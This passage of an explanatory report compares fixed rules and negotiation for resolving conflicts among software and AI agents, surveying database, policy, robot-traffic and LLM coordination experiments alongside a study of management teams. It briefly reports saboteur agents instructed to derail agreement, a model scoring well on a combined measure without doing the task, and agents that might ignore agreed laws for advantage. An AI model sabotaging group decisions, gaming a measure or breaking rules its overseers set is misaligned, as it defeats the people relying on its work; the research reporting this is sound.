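The third row shows how rewording a request can remove a conflict. If two offices each want to give a new employee the number 5, they have to consult each other. If they instead ask for any unused number, one office can use odd numbers and the other even numbers without any discussion.

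Suppose two batteries feed a cable that can carry at most 0.5 megawatts. One agent raises the first battery's output to 0.34 megawatts, and another agent does the same with the second. Either change alone would stay within the limit, but together the batteries send 0.68 megawatts.

Avoiding coordination can save a lot of time. Operations that conflict over the same record must run one at a time, so if each takes $d$ seconds, the system can complete at most $1/d$ of them per second. Bailis and colleagues estimate that agreement between data centres in Virginia and Oregon takes 83 milliseconds, which allows about 12 such operations a second. Agreement among eight regions around the world allows slightly more than two.

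They also analysed a standard database test modelled on a wholesale supplier. Ten of its twelve invariants needed no coordination, and the other two required orders to be numbered in an unbroken sequence. Their prototype coordinated orders only in a brief step on a single server, and handled about 640,000 new orders a second on eight servers. A version that locked records levelled off at 40,000. The researchers built both versions themselves and the test represents one kind of business, so the size of the gain will differ elsewhere.

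The analysis protects only the invariants that somebody has written down. If nobody specifies that a balance must stay above zero, the analysis will classify withdrawals as safe.

### Dividing a shared limit into quotas

The bank can let disconnected branches pay out money safely if it divides the balance among them beforehand. Balegas, Serra and colleagues (2015), in *Extending Eventually Consistent Cloud Databases for Enforcing Numeric Invariants*, treat the difference between a total and its limit as a stock of rights to spend. In their example, a counter stands at 40 and must not fall below 10, so there are 30 rights, and three copies can have ten each. A copy with enough rights can subtract from the counter without contacting the others.

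With two branches and a balance of 100, each branch gets a quota of 50, so together they can't pay out more than 100, whatever happens to the link. When the two requests for 70 arrive, both branches refuse, and the account stays at 100.

The drawback is that the account held enough to pay one of those customers. Even if only one had come in that day, the branch would have refused to pay 70 from an account that held 100. Splitting the balance among more branches makes this worse. With ten branches, each would have a quota of ten and could not pay out 11 on its own.

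If the link is working, a branch that runs short can ask another for some of its quota. A transfer of 20 would leave the branches with 70 and 30, and the first could then pay. The branches must exchange messages again, but only for the requests that need a transfer. They can also rebalance their quotas at quiet times, before any customer is waiting.

The method is safe even when a branch has old information. A branch always has an up-to-date record of what it has spent or given away, because no other branch can spend its quota. It may not yet have a record of a transfer from another branch, in which case it underestimates its quota and refuses spending it could have allowed.

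A new use of quotas is to limit what AI agents spend when they delegate work to one another. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation*, give an example in which an ordinary quota fails. A coordinating agent is allowed two payments and authorizes two workers to make one each. Worker B makes its payment. Worker A sends its payment too, but the reply gets lost. After a wait, the coordinator assumes that worker A has failed and authorizes worker B to make the second payment instead, which it does. Worker A's original payment then goes through, so three payments are made on a budget of two.

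Under Zhu and Wang's rule, an uncertain payment counts against the budget until reliable evidence shows whether it went through, because silence doesn't prove that nothing happened. If no evidence ever arrives, the system writes off that part of the budget, so some money may stay unspent for good to avoid overspending. Zhu and Wang's proof that the rule is safe assumes, among other things, that every payment passes through a gateway that checks it. They tested the rule on formal models and two programs that they deliberately crashed, so its performance in a working company is unknown.

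Zhu and Wang also show that the budget has to be divided. An unassigned unit can't stay available on both sides of a broken link, because neither side can tell whether the other has used it.

Quotas suit limits on amounts. *Conflict-free Replicated Data Types* (2018), a later overview of research on merging copies, leaves open which other invariants similar methods could enforce. A battery must either charge or discharge, and that choice can't be divided, so the owners need a rule for which side prevails.

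### Precedence among policies

Companies control large computer systems partly through policies, which are written rules about who may or must do what. Research on conflicts between policies goes back at least to *Policy Conflict Analysis in Distributed System Management* (Moffett and Sloman, 1993). *Conflict analysis for management policies* (Lupu and Sloman, 1997) distinguishes authorisation policies, which permit or forbid an action on a set of objects, from obligation policies, which require someone to take an action or refrain from it. One policy may permit or require what another forbids.

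Such clashes arise because policies cover overlapping groups. For example, a rule about all batteries and a rule about the cost agent both apply when the cost agent uses a battery. Lupu and Sloman think preventing these overlaps is neither possible nor desirable, and many of them do no harm. Giving some policies precedence over others leaves fewer clashes for a person to examine. In *Flexible Resolution of Authorisation Conflicts in Distributed Systems*, Dong, Russello and Dulay also regard conflicts as inevitable once a hierarchy contains both permissions and prohibitions.

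Three principles of precedence are common: a prohibition overrides a permission, a specific policy overrides a general one, and a newer policy overrides an older one. Lawyers apply the second and third to statutes. Each principle is sensible, but they can give conflicting results.

Suppose that in January the owners permit the cost agent to discharge battery B to any level during its monthly test. In March they forbid all agents from discharging any battery below half charge. When the April test begins, battery B is at 45 per cent.

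| Principle | Policy that prevails | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibition over permission | March | The test stops |
| Specific over general | January | The test continues |
| Newer over older | March | The test stops |

The owners have to rank the principles as well as the policies. Counting how many principles favor each policy doesn't work, because the third principle would have favored the other policy if the owners had written the two in the opposite order. The ranking should reflect which mistake would do more harm. Here, putting prohibition first risks a missed test at worst, while putting the specific policy first could leave the battery empty when an outage begins.

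Each principle also has its own weaknesses. If prohibitions take priority, an exception can't be added without rewriting the prohibition. This principle also can't settle a conflict between a policy that requires charging and one that requires discharging, because neither is a permission or a prohibition. If newer policies take priority, someone can cancel an old safety rule without knowing it exists.

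Specificity can't settle a conflict when neither policy's scope falls within the other's. For example, "No agent may discharge battery B" and "the cost agent may discharge any battery" both apply to the cost agent on battery B. Neither is more specific, because the first is narrower about the battery and the second is narrower about the agent. The owners therefore need a second principle for such cases.

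Another rule is to give every policy a number and let the highest prevail. This settles any conflict between policies with different numbers, but it works badly when several departments choose the numbers. One department may give a 7 to a policy that another would give a 3, and each has a reason to rate its own policies highly.

If a ranking always produces a single winner, two machines can use it to reach the same answer without exchanging a message, in ordinary code and within the decision window. Both must hold the same set of policies, because a machine that missed last week's update may permit an action that the other forbids.

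Precedence rules can only resolve conflicts between policies that contradict each other. Lupu and Sloman describe two policies, one letting a manager sign cheques and the other letting the same manager approve payments. Each is harmless alone, and neither forbids what the other permits. Together they break the principle that no single person should control both steps, since someone who did could easily commit fraud. A checker can detect this problem only if it has been given the principle.

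Janz and colleagues consider methods such as priority dependable and easy to understand, but think they scale badly to many agents with conflicting preferences.

### Laws for a population of agents

Designers can also try to prevent conflicts by restricting how everyone behaves. *On social laws for artificial agent societies* (Shoham and Tennenholtz, 1995) describes a planned building at Stanford University with about 100 mobile robots, each programmed by a different member of the department. One person could hardly write all the programs, and would have to revise them whenever a robot arrived or left. But if everyone programmed their robots without restriction, the robots might have to negotiate at every step or call on a central controller so often that it couldn't keep up.

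Shoham and Tennenholtz propose a social law that all the robots' programmers accept beforehand. If every robot keeps to the right of the path, there are no head-on collisions. Each programmer gives up plans that involve driving on the left, and in return can rely on everyone else to do the same.

One mathematical test of the idea uses a square grid of $n$ rows and $n$ columns, where a robot can move to a neighbouring cell or stay where it is, and two robots collide if they are in the same cell. The first traffic law makes all robots follow one winding route that visits every cell and returns to its start. All robots move one cell at a time and never stop, so the distances between them along the route stay the same and they can't collide, even without sensors.

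This safety can make trips much longer. The law guarantees that a robot reaches its destination, but the number of steps can grow with $n^2$. On a grid of 100 rows and 100 columns, a robot whose destination is the cell directly behind it has to take 9,999 steps.

Robots that can detect others one cell away can do much better. They could give way to a robot coming from the right, as drivers do, but Shoham and Tennenholtz warn that simple laws of this kind soon lead to deadlock. If four robots reach a crossroads from four directions, each has another on its right, and all four wait, like the philosophers with one fork each.

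The second traffic law avoids this by laying a network of one-way main roads over the grid, with neighbouring roads running in opposite directions. The first robot to arrive at a junction goes first, and if two arrive together, the one travelling along a column has priority. Robots leave the main roads only to reach a destination inside a block, where a further restriction applies. Shoham and Tennenholtz admit that this restriction looks strange compared with ordinary traffic rules, but their results depend on it. Robots following the second law avoid collisions and deadlocks and can still plan routes close to the shortest.

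A good law has to be strict enough to prevent harm and loose enough to let the agents do their work. A law against all movement would prevent every collision, but it would also stop agents that need to move from doing their work. In *Minimal Social Laws*, Fitoussi and Tennenholtz (1998) call a law useful if it lets the agents achieve their goals, and minimal if it does so with as few restrictions as possible. With fewer restrictions, an agent can more easily change its plans when its abilities or goals change, without disturbing the others.

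Shoham and Tennenholtz designed their traffic laws by hand. They also asked whether a computer could find a useful law from a description of what the agents can do and which goals they may have. In general this problem is NP-complete, so a computer can check a proposed solution quickly, but no known method is sure to find one quickly as the problem grows. Most computer scientists doubt that such a method exists.

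Finding a suitable law by checking every possible one can take too long. Suppose the law must allow or forbid each of 50 combinations of a situation and an action. There are $2^{50}$ possible laws, and a computer that checked a million a second would need about 36 years to check them all. With 60 combinations, it would need more than 36,000 years. Cleverer methods are often much faster, but none is known to be much faster in all cases. Shoham and Tennenholtz identify restrictions on the problem that make it solvable in a reasonable time.

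The designers do the computation before the robots start work, so slow computation matters less than it would during a conflict. They may have to repeat the computation when new kinds of robots arrive or the robots' tasks change.

The guarantees also depend on agents obeying the law they are given. Tennenholtz (1998) notes that the theory assumes they will, although agents with different designers may find it irrational to follow some laws. For example, a robot might reach its destination sooner by ignoring the one-way roads, as long as all the others keep to them.

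## How do fixed rules and negotiation compare in tests with AI agents?

Dijkstra's philosophers follow the numbering rule because they are programmed to. An agent built on a language model reads a description of its situation and picks an action, so it may misread or ignore a rule. But it can also discuss the conflict in plain language, which Dijkstra's programs could not. Several research groups have tested how well such agents settle conflicts with fixed rules and with negotiation.

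### Language models at the philosophers' table

Hasan and BusiReddyGari adapted Dijkstra's dining philosophers problem for language models, with five copies of the same model as the philosophers. At each of up to 30 steps, every philosopher chooses to take its left fork, take its right fork, put down what it holds, or wait. In the main version, all five choose at once, without seeing each other's choices. If two reach for the same fork, the lower-numbered philosopher gets it. A philosopher who ends a step with both forks eats, and the forks return to the table.

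A run counts as deadlocked once all the forks are taken and nobody holds two. This test is strict because a philosopher could still put a fork down at the next step. A run also counts as deadlocked if time runs out before everyone has eaten enough.

The standard instructions include a warning about deadlock but no method for avoiding it. The following results are from tests with those instructions and no messages.

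| Agents | Runs | Deadlocked | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30 | 90% | 74–97% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 30 | 77% | 59–88% |
| Grok 4.1 | 20 | 70% | 48–86% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 20 | 55% | 34–74% |
| GPT-5.2 | 20 | 25% | 11–47% |
| Random choices | 30 | 13% | 5–30% |

Every model deadlocked more often than a program choosing at random, although for GPT-5.2 the difference could be due to chance. This is probably because five copies of one model, reading the same description, tend to reach the same conclusion. If all five decide to start with the left fork, they deadlock in one step. Random choice provides the difference that Chandy and Misra said identical parties need to resolve a conflict.

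Hasan and BusiReddyGari then changed the instructions for Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model that had done worst, or let its copies exchange messages before each step.

| Change | Deadlocked | Meals per step, whole group | Evenness of shares (1 = equal) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 0.146 | 0.83 |
| One round of messages | 87% | 0.141 | 0.88 |
| Three rounds of messages | 0% | 0.557 | 0.69 |
| Five rounds of messages | 5% | 0.532 | 0.64 |
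| A rule about which fork to take first | 0% | 0.733 | 0.41 |
| Advice to think about what the neighbours will do | 5% | 0.585 | 0.62 |
| Advice to wait a turn or two sometimes | 0% | 0.275 | 0.51 |

One round of messages made almost no difference. All five copies announced their plans simultaneously and then acted simultaneously, so a copy that saw a clash coming couldn't tell the others how it would respond. With three rounds, they had time to settle on who would hold back, but even then they did what they had announced only 76 per cent of the time.

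Under the rule, even-numbered philosophers take the right fork first and odd-numbered philosophers take the left. A deadlock requires every philosopher to be holding the fork on the same side. The rule prevents this because some neighbours reach for the same fork first, so one of them has to wait without a fork. Dijkstra's solution, which numbers the forks instead, works for a similar reason.

The rule also produced more meals than negotiation, about 22 in a 30-step run compared with 17 with three rounds of messages. The rule used one model call per agent per step, while three rounds of messages used four to five times as many. Each negotiated meal therefore took five to seven times as many calls as a meal under the rule.

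However, negotiation led to more evenly shared meals, while the rule gave the most uneven shares of any version in the experiment. A probable cause is that the lower-numbered philosopher always wins a contested fork, so the same philosophers keep losing. But the text containing the rule also left out the standard instruction to share the meals fairly, so the rule itself may not have caused all of the unevenness. The number of meals was identical in all 20 runs with the rule, which suggests that the copies followed it exactly although nothing forced them to.

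One round of messages didn't help Llama 4 Maverick either, and it deadlocked in 93 per cent of those runs. Hasan and BusiReddyGari tested the other changes only on Gemini, with 20 runs each. Even if none of the 20 runs deadlocks, the true rate could be as high as 16.1 per cent. The 5 per cent in the table is a single run, so the data can't distinguish it from zero. This uncertainty matters most for the advice to think about the neighbours, which included a hint to wait if everyone seemed likely to grab at once. The advice avoided deadlock about as well as the rule did, without any messages, but agents ate more meals under the rule.

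With the standard instructions, increasing the number of philosophers to ten also cut Gemini's deadlock rate from 90 to 10 per cent, because a deadlock requires all ten to hold exactly one fork at the same time. Letting the copies remember earlier steps had no detectable effect.

Taking turns is also a fixed rule, but it doesn't ensure that agents use their turns. When the philosophers acted one after another, three of the five models never deadlocked, but Claude Opus 4.5 deadlocked in 60 per cent of runs and Grok 4.1 in 25 per cent. Claude chose to wait in about 36 per cent of its actions, and many of its runs reached the time limit.

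Newer models still deadlock. In *Reward and Behavioral Measures of LLM Coordination in Dining Philosophers*, Hasan and BusiReddyGari (2026) gave each philosopher five turns, in an order shuffled every round. Over 30 runs per model, Claude Opus 4.7 and Grok 4.2 each deadlocked in 10 per cent, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 30 per cent and GPT-5.4 in 53 per cent. These rates aren't comparable with the earlier ones because the set-up differs. The experiment also had no rule about forks and no round of messages.

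The same experiment shows the danger of counting only deadlocks. A smaller model, Mistral-Small 24B, avoided deadlock in 83 per cent of runs but never ate a meal. It still scored 0.83 on the experiment's combined measure, close to the best model's 0.87, because the measure gives a full point for avoiding deadlock. A rule under which every agent waited forever would also score well.

### Batteries, diesel and a weighted average

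The philosophers' standard instructions are to maximise the whole group's meals, but the two agents that Poudel and colleagues tested have opposed objectives, which conflict over diesel use as well as the batteries. The cost agent would draw 0.6 megawatts from two diesel generators and 0.34 megawatts from the batteries, while the reserve agent would save the diesel and charge the batteries.

Poudel and colleagues at the US Pacific Northwest National Laboratory compared three ways of settling conflicts between AI agents. The agents could exchange offers directly, send their offers to a third language model acting as mediator, or send them to a fixed procedure in ordinary code. Each agent kept its objective private and could use software to calculate its ideal settings and the effect of a compromise.

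The fixed procedure averages the proposals in every round, with more weight for an agent that has moved towards the last average. If $x_{i,k}$ is agent $i$'s proposal in round $k$, the new centre is

$$c_k = \frac{\sum_i w_{i,k}\,x_{i,k}}{\sum_i w_{i,k}}, \qquad w_{i,k} = \frac{d(x_{i,0},\,c_{k-1})}{d(x_{i,k},\,c_{k-1})},$$

where $d$ is the distance between two proposals and $x_{i,0}$ is the agent's opening proposal. All weights are 1 in the opening round.

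Suppose that agents A and B have to set the output of one generator. A opens at 0.6 and B at 0, so the centre is 0.3. A then moves to 0.4 while B stays put. A began 0.3 away from the centre and is now 0.1 away, so its weight is 3, while B's is still 1. The new centre is

$$\frac{3 \times 0.4 + 1 \times 0}{3 + 1} = 0.3.$$

An ordinary average would have fallen to 0.2, so A would have lost ground by making a concession. The weights remove that penalty.

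With two agents and a single number, however, the weighted procedure only splits the difference between the opening proposals. An agent's weight multiplied by its distance from the centre always equals its opening distance, which is the same for both agents. Their pulls therefore cancel, and the centre stays at 0.3 as long as each agent remains on its own side of it. Splitting the difference rewards exaggeration. If A had opened at 1.0, the centre would have been 0.5. The test gave little room for exaggeration, because the instructions told the cost agent to open with its true ideal.

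The formula becomes more useful when there are two things to settle. Suppose A wants 0.6 from the diesel generators and 0.3 from the batteries, while B wants to use no diesel and to charge the batteries at 0.3. The opening centre is 0.3 for diesel and 0 for the batteries. A then gives way on diesel and proposes 0.3 for each, while B gives way on the batteries and proposes 0 for each. The two proposals are equally far from the centre, so they get equal weights and the new centre is 0.15 for each. Diesel has fallen, as B wanted, and battery output has risen, as A wanted.

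Poudel and colleagues ran 20 trials each of direct negotiation, negotiation with a mediator, and a fixed procedure, then traced one randomly chosen trial of each in detail. In the direct negotiation trial, the agents agreed after five rounds to use no diesel and draw about 0.24 megawatts from the batteries. With a mediator, they needed nine rounds. Under the fixed procedure, they had not agreed after ten rounds, because the reserve agent made smaller and smaller concessions and would not switch from charging to discharging. The procedure's fallback then used the last weighted average as the setting.

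The table gives the average results on a scale where 1 is an agent's ideal.

| Method | Cost agent | Reserve agent |
|---|---|---|
| Direct negotiation | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Mediator | 0.51 | 0.63 |
| Fixed procedure | 0.63 | 0.56 |
| Midpoint of the opening proposals | 0.50 | 0.50 |

On average, the fixed procedure left each agent only 0.04 worse off than direct negotiation did. Poudel and colleagues found that direct negotiation came closest to the best attainable trade-offs, but its results varied most from trial to trial and shared the sacrifice least evenly. The averages don't show that unevenness, because the two agents' averages differ by 0.07 under both direct negotiation and the fixed procedure, and by 0.12 under the mediator. The finding of unevenness therefore depends on the spread of individual trials. All the trials replay the same hour with the batteries half full, so they measure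 how much the models' behaviour varies but provide little evidence of how the methods would handle other conflicts.

The experiment did not test a simple order of precedence, such as "reserves before cost", but its scores can be calculated from the scale. Each agent scores 1 at its own ideal and 0.5 at the midpoint between the two ideals. Because both objectives are linear, each agent must score 0 at the other's ideal. "Reserves before cost" would therefore give the reserve agent 1 and the cost agent 0. If the two scores can be added, the total is 1.0, compared with 1.19 for the fixed procedure and 1.27 for direct negotiation.

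A more detailed precedence rule could do better. If the reserve agent controlled the diesel generators and the cost agent controlled the batteries, the result would be no diesel generation and a battery discharge of 0.34 megawatts. This is close to the deal the agents negotiated, and it would take no rounds of negotiation. But the rule's author would have to know beforehand that the batteries matter more to the cost agent than the generators do. The negotiating agents reached their deal without either having to reveal its objective.

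### Voting or talking until enough agents agree

More of the research on language models concerns agents that all want the right answer to a question. They disagree about facts or reasoning, and the designer has to decide how the discussion ends.

Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues (2025), in *Voting or Consensus?*, compared seven ways of ending a discussion between AI agents. Three copies of a model from Meta's Llama 3 family, each playing a different expert, discussed questions from six standard tests for up to five turns. Under the consensus methods, they talked until a majority, two-thirds or all of them agreed. Under the voting methods, they talked for three turns and then voted, with another turn of discussion after a tie.

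With the smaller Llama model, voting scored an average of 13.2 points higher than consensus on three reasoning tests, while consensus scored 2.8 points higher on three knowledge tests. The reasoning advantage came almost entirely from two of the tests. It was 26.4 points on a set of murder mysteries, 13.1 on a reading test and 0.2 on questions that need several steps. On the murder mysteries, the small model often failed to follow its instructions, both alone and under consensus. The larger Llama model didn't have this problem, and the large gap disappeared. Without the mysteries, the small model's average advantage from voting falls to 6.7 points.

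Consensus took 1.42 rounds on average and voting took 3.38. Voting took longer mainly because the agents had to talk for three turns before they could vote. Most voting methods then produced a winner almost immediately.

Approval voting lets each agent vote for as many answers as it likes. In 59 per cent of cases it produced no decision before the discussion ended, because the agents tended to approve everything and the answers tied. With agents that approve so readily, approval voting needs a tie-breaker.

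The choice of method also depends on the model. In *L-MAD*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) ran similar discussions on 264 questions about Japanese law. One question asks whether a guardian can cancel a purchase of daily necessities that an adult under guardianship made without the guardian's consent. (The guardian can't, because the law makes an exception for such purchases.) Their consensus method requires unanimity but falls back to two-thirds agreement if the agents reach the turn limit.

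| Model | One agent alone | Consensus | Voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 89.2% | 88.6% | 85.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 80.9% | 88.5% | 84.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 81.6% | 87.2% | 89.4% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 71.9% | 64.5% | 68.5% |

Consensus did better with the two larger models and voting with the two smaller ones. Nguyen and colleagues think that strong models correct each other's mistakes in discussion, whereas weak ones adopt whichever answer comes first. The differences are small, though. With Qwen3-8B, voting produced about six more correct answers than consensus. With two of the four models, neither method beat a single agent, so it might have been better to skip the discussion in those cases.

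Kaesberg et al. and Nguyen et al. both found that accuracy tends to rise with more agents and fall with more rounds of discussion. For a fixed number of model calls, these results favour asking more agents over letting a few argue for longer.

### Waiting for the slowest agent

A round of discussion usually ends when the last agent has answered. In *Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents*, Ruan, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured the resulting delay when GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-R1 work together. The last two columns below show the paper's average number of rounds multiplied by the slowest model's time and by the middle model's time.

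| Questions | Rounds | Fastest model | Middle model | Slowest model | Total, waiting for all three | Total, waiting for two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| School arithmetic | 2.0 | 1.3 s | 4.4 s | 15.2 s | 30 s | 9 s |
| General knowledge | 2.3 | 2.5 s | 5.8 s | 45.0 s | 1 min 44 s | 13 s |
| Competition mathematics | 4.1 | 5.8 s | 29.4 s | 370.6 s | 25 min | 2 min |

Leaving out one slow model may not solve the problem, because the slowest model varies from round to round. On the arithmetic questions, DeepSeek-R1 was slowest in half the rounds and GPT-5-mini in 42 per cent.

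Stopping as soon as two of the three agents agree avoids most of the delay, but a majority can change its mind. In one example, two agents answer 17 and one answers 13. After they read each other's reasoning, two answer 13, which is correct. Ruan and colleagues therefore propose accepting an answer only when enough agents have given it for enough rounds in a row. If the rule requires two agents and two rounds, 17 fails in the second round, and 13 passes in the third if two agents still give it. The system can then cancel any work still in progress.

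They report that this cut the average delay by a factor of 1.2 to 20, with accuracy within 2.5 per cent of the other methods. The pre-agreed rule here makes negotiation faster without replacing it. The negotiation would still miss the battery's five-second deadline, since even school arithmetic takes about nine seconds when the system waits for two models.

Ruan and colleagues also prove that the answers never get worse from round to round, assuming that an agent who reads several answers always produces one at least as good as the best of them. Their own figures contradict a strict reading of that assumption. Llama 3.1-8B solved 3 per cent of the competition problems alone and 54 per cent after reading DeepSeek-R1's solutions. But DeepSeek-R1 had solved 70 per cent, so Llama must sometimes have read a correct solution and still given a wrong answer. The finding that long discussions lower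 accuracy is another reason to doubt the assumption.

### Faulty agents and stubborn ones

Agreement is harder when some participants work against it. In *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, Anand and Pappas (2026) asked 15 honest agents to agree on any whole number from 0 to 50. They added saboteurs instructed to drive the others' proposals apart by proposing very low or very high numbers. Every agent could see all the proposals from the previous round but did not know which agents were honest.

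Mathematicians solved a version of this problem decades ago. Some fixed procedure can guarantee agreement among $N$ agents, of whom $B$ are faulty, if and only if

$$N \geq 3B + 1.$$

With 15 honest agents, this allows up to seven saboteurs, since the total is then $3 \times 7 + 1 = 22$. But the guarantee applies only to agents that follow the right procedure, and a language model told to move towards the others' numbers is not following it.

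The unaided agents often failed to agree well within this limit. In batches of ten games with two saboteurs, they agreed in zero to eight games, depending on the settings and luck. They also failed in some games with no saboteurs.

Anand and Pappas then added a filter in ordinary code. Before an honest agent reads the proposals, the filter removes the $B$ lowest and the $B$ highest. Suppose seven agents, two of them faulty, propose

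$$0,\ 20,\ 22,\ 23,\ 24,\ 25,\ 49.$$

The filter removes the two lowest proposals, 0 and 20, and the two highest, 25 and 49. Two of these were honest, but losing them does no harm because the remaining proposals, 22, 23 and 24, are close together. With the filter, the agents agreed in nearly every game. It also worked when the researchers set it for six saboteurs and there were only four, two or none.

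The filter still worked with more than seven saboteurs, beyond the mathematical limit. Anand and Pappas explain that their saboteurs were easy to beat because they proposed the extreme values that the filter is built to remove. A cleverer saboteur could propose a number inside the honest range. The model was also very small, with about three billion parameters, and the honest agents had no stake in which number was chosen.

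When agents care which option is chosen, the choice of model makes a great difference. Jones, Edwards and Hoffmann (2026), in *Drivers of LLM Consensus Formation Under Competing Incentives*, placed 36 copies of a model in a network where each could see only its neighbours' choices. The copies had to agree on red or blue within 50 rounds. Half would earn £0.20 if every copy chose red and £0.15 if every copy chose blue, and these payoffs were reversed for the other half. No copy would earn anything unless all 36 agreed.

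Six open models, which anyone can download, reached agreement in 165 of 2,160 games (8 per cent). ChatGPT 5.6-sol, a newer commercial model, reached agreement in 129 of 180 (72 per cent). In earlier experiments with similar games, people succeeded 18 to 95 per cent of the time, depending on the conditions.

ChatGPT was quicker to give up its preferred colour when most of its neighbours had chosen the other one, but this didn't always help. In a network of nine tight groups of four, each group could settle on its own colour and have little reason to change. Copies of ChatGPT failed in all 30 games on this network when they couldn't send messages, and succeeded in 18 of 30 when they could write to their neighbours. On each of the other networks, they succeeded in at least 23 of 30 games, even without messages.

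Giving agents more ways to communicate could make agreement less likely. Agents using Mistral Large, one of the open models, reached agreement in 28 of 30 games when every message went to the whole network, but in only 13 when they could also send private messages.

Jones and colleagues did not test a fixed rule, but this game suits one very well. If the players agreed beforehand to choose red whenever they disagreed, they would all earn something in the first round, £6.30 in total. Half of them prefer each colour, so blue would give the same total, and they could toss a coin beforehand to keep the choice fair. ChatGPT's success rate corresponds to an average of about £4.50 a game, and a 20-round game requires 720 calls to the model. The rule would work only if the copies followed it, and one open model never switched from its preferred colour in 30 games.

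### What the tests compare

These experiments use "rule" and "consensus" for different things, and many of them compare two procedures that the designer had fixed in advance.

| Test | Fixed rule | Alternative | Do the agents want different outcomes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hasan and BusiReddyGari | Which fork to take first | Rounds of messages | No, the instructions ask for the most meals overall |
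| Poudel and colleagues | Weighted average after ten rounds | Direct or mediated negotiation | Yes |
| Kaesberg and colleagues | Voting | Talking until enough agree | No |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Voting | Talking, with two-thirds as a fallback | No |
| Ruan and colleagues | When to stop talking | Waiting for every agent | No |
| Anand and Pappas | Removing extreme proposals | Unfiltered proposals | Only the saboteurs |
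| Jones and colleagues | None | Watching neighbours, with or without messages | Yes |

Only the power-grid experiment compares a fixed procedure with free negotiation between agents with opposed aims, and its procedure still takes up to ten rounds to collect offers. The dining-philosophers experiment gives the cleanest comparison between discussion and a rule that needs none. The rule did better on output and number of calls, but the test covered only one model and one kind of conflict. The philosophers also shared a goal, so they had little reason to break a rule that made some of them eat less.

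None of the experiments makes the agents decide within a few seconds or accept whatever happens if they don't. Most of their limits are on the number of rounds, and the agents face no penalty for a slow round. This favours negotiation, because in a live system the battery would have had to be set before the second offer arrived.

Other features of the experiments also give rules an advantage. The researchers knew which conflict was coming and chose a rule that fits it. The conflicts are also visible to the agents, since a philosopher can see that a fork is missing and the cost agent can see that the other proposal differs from its own. None of the experiments includes a hidden conflict, such as two changes to a program that each work alone but fail when combined.

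## How do organisations of people decide quickly when they disagree?

Most of the AI agents in these tests had nobody above them who could end an argument. Managers in a company usually have a boss who can, and how the boss uses that authority affects how quickly they decide. *Making Fast Strategic Decisions in High-Velocity Environments* (Eisenhardt, 1989) studied major decisions at eight microcomputer firms in 1984 and 1985, when technology and competition were changing so fast that information was often out of date.

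### Eight computer firms

The firms had between 50 and 500 employees, and Eisenhardt gave them false names. Her research group interviewed every member of each top management team, 53 people in all, about one or two decisions per firm. The interviewers worked in pairs and asked what had happened and when, rather than what people thought of it. Each decision's duration ran from the first deliberate step, such as arranging a meeting, until the team committed to act.

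Four teams were fast and four were slow. When they disagreed, the fast teams all first tried to reach agreement with everyone involved. If that failed, the chief executive, often together with the vice-president responsible for the area, decided after hearing the others. A vice-president at one of the firms called this "consensus with qualification".

| Firm | Question | Months | What ended the discussion |
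|---|---|---|---|
| Triumph | A new strategy? Which new product? | 1.5 each | Consensus with qualification |
| Forefront | A new product? | 2 | Consensus with qualification |
| Zap | An alliance, or a sale of shares to the public? | 3 | Consensus with qualification |
| Promise | A new strategy? | 4 | Consensus with qualification |
| Omicron | A new strategy? | 12 | The main opponent left the firm |
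| Omicron | Which new strategy? | 6 | The board demanded an answer |
| Neutron | An alliance? | 12 | The firm's own product was running too late |
| Alpha | An IBM-compatible product? | 12 | The annual meeting was approaching |
| Presidential | A new product? | 18 | Several opponents left the firm |

The five decisions at the fast firms took 2.4 months on average, and the five at the slow firms took 12. (Eisenhardt gives averages of 2.8 and 14 months, which don't match the durations she lists.)

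Triumph and Omicron faced much the same question. In six weeks, Triumph's managers chose a new strategy and a new product, scheduled three product releases and drew up new budgets for the whole firm. Omicron's managers took a year to decide that they needed a new strategy and another six months to choose one, and they still had no budgets or engineering plans for it.

### Agree if possible, otherwise one person decides

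At Forefront, some managers feared that a new product would take engineers away from a more innovative one already in design. Others wanted the new product to counter a competitor, and a third group preferred to extend an existing product. The team pushed for consensus in a series of meetings, and then the chief executive chose. The firm had its decision within two months, though some vice-presidents still disagreed.

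A simple calculation shows what the second step adds. Suppose a team meets once a week, and each meeting has a one-in-five chance of ending in agreement. The team will need five meetings on average, and about one dispute in nine will still be open after ten. Now suppose the chief executive decides at the end of the fourth meeting if the team hasn't agreed by then. The team always holds the first meeting, needs the second with probability 0.8, and so on, so the average number of meetings is

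$$1 + 0.8 + 0.8^2 + 0.8^3 \approx 2.95.$$

No dispute now lasts longer than four weeks, and the team still settles 59 per cent of disputes by itself. The calculation makes waiting for full consensus look better than it is, because it assumes that teams will eventually agree. Managers sometimes have honest, lasting differences that more meetings won't resolve.

Having someone who will decide also weakens the holdouts that Buchanan and Tullock worried about, because a manager can no longer block the decision by refusing every compromise. But a manager who expects the chief executive's support still has little reason to compromise, so managers are more likely to reach agreement through discussion when nobody is sure what the chief executive will decide.

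According to Eisenhardt, managers liked this procedure because most of them wanted to be heard on everything but to decide only in their own area. One vice-president at Zap was happy just to give her views. Even at Omicron, where the team waited for consensus, one vice-president would have preferred the chief executive to dictate, because there were more pressing problems than another meeting.

Consensus with qualification has no fixed deadline, so it is not quite a complete rule. At Triumph, the chief executive sensed when everyone had said enough. This works only if the person in charge is willing to stop the discussion. Software agents would need a stated limit, such as three rounds of offers or three seconds.

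The procedure also relies on a superior whom everyone already accepts. A company whose AI agents act for different departments could name a manager for each kind of conflict to decide when the agents can't agree, although that manager may not be able to keep up with them. Rival firms have no common superior, so they would have to appoint one before the first dispute.

### Waiting for agreement or for a deadline

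Presidential's managers did everything by consensus. They argued for a year over whether to develop a product with an American partner, and decided only after several vice-presidents who opposed the plan had left. One manager told the researchers that consensus "essentially gave everyone veto power". Omicron's managers also waited about a year, until the vice-president of marketing, the main opponent of a new strategy, left the firm.

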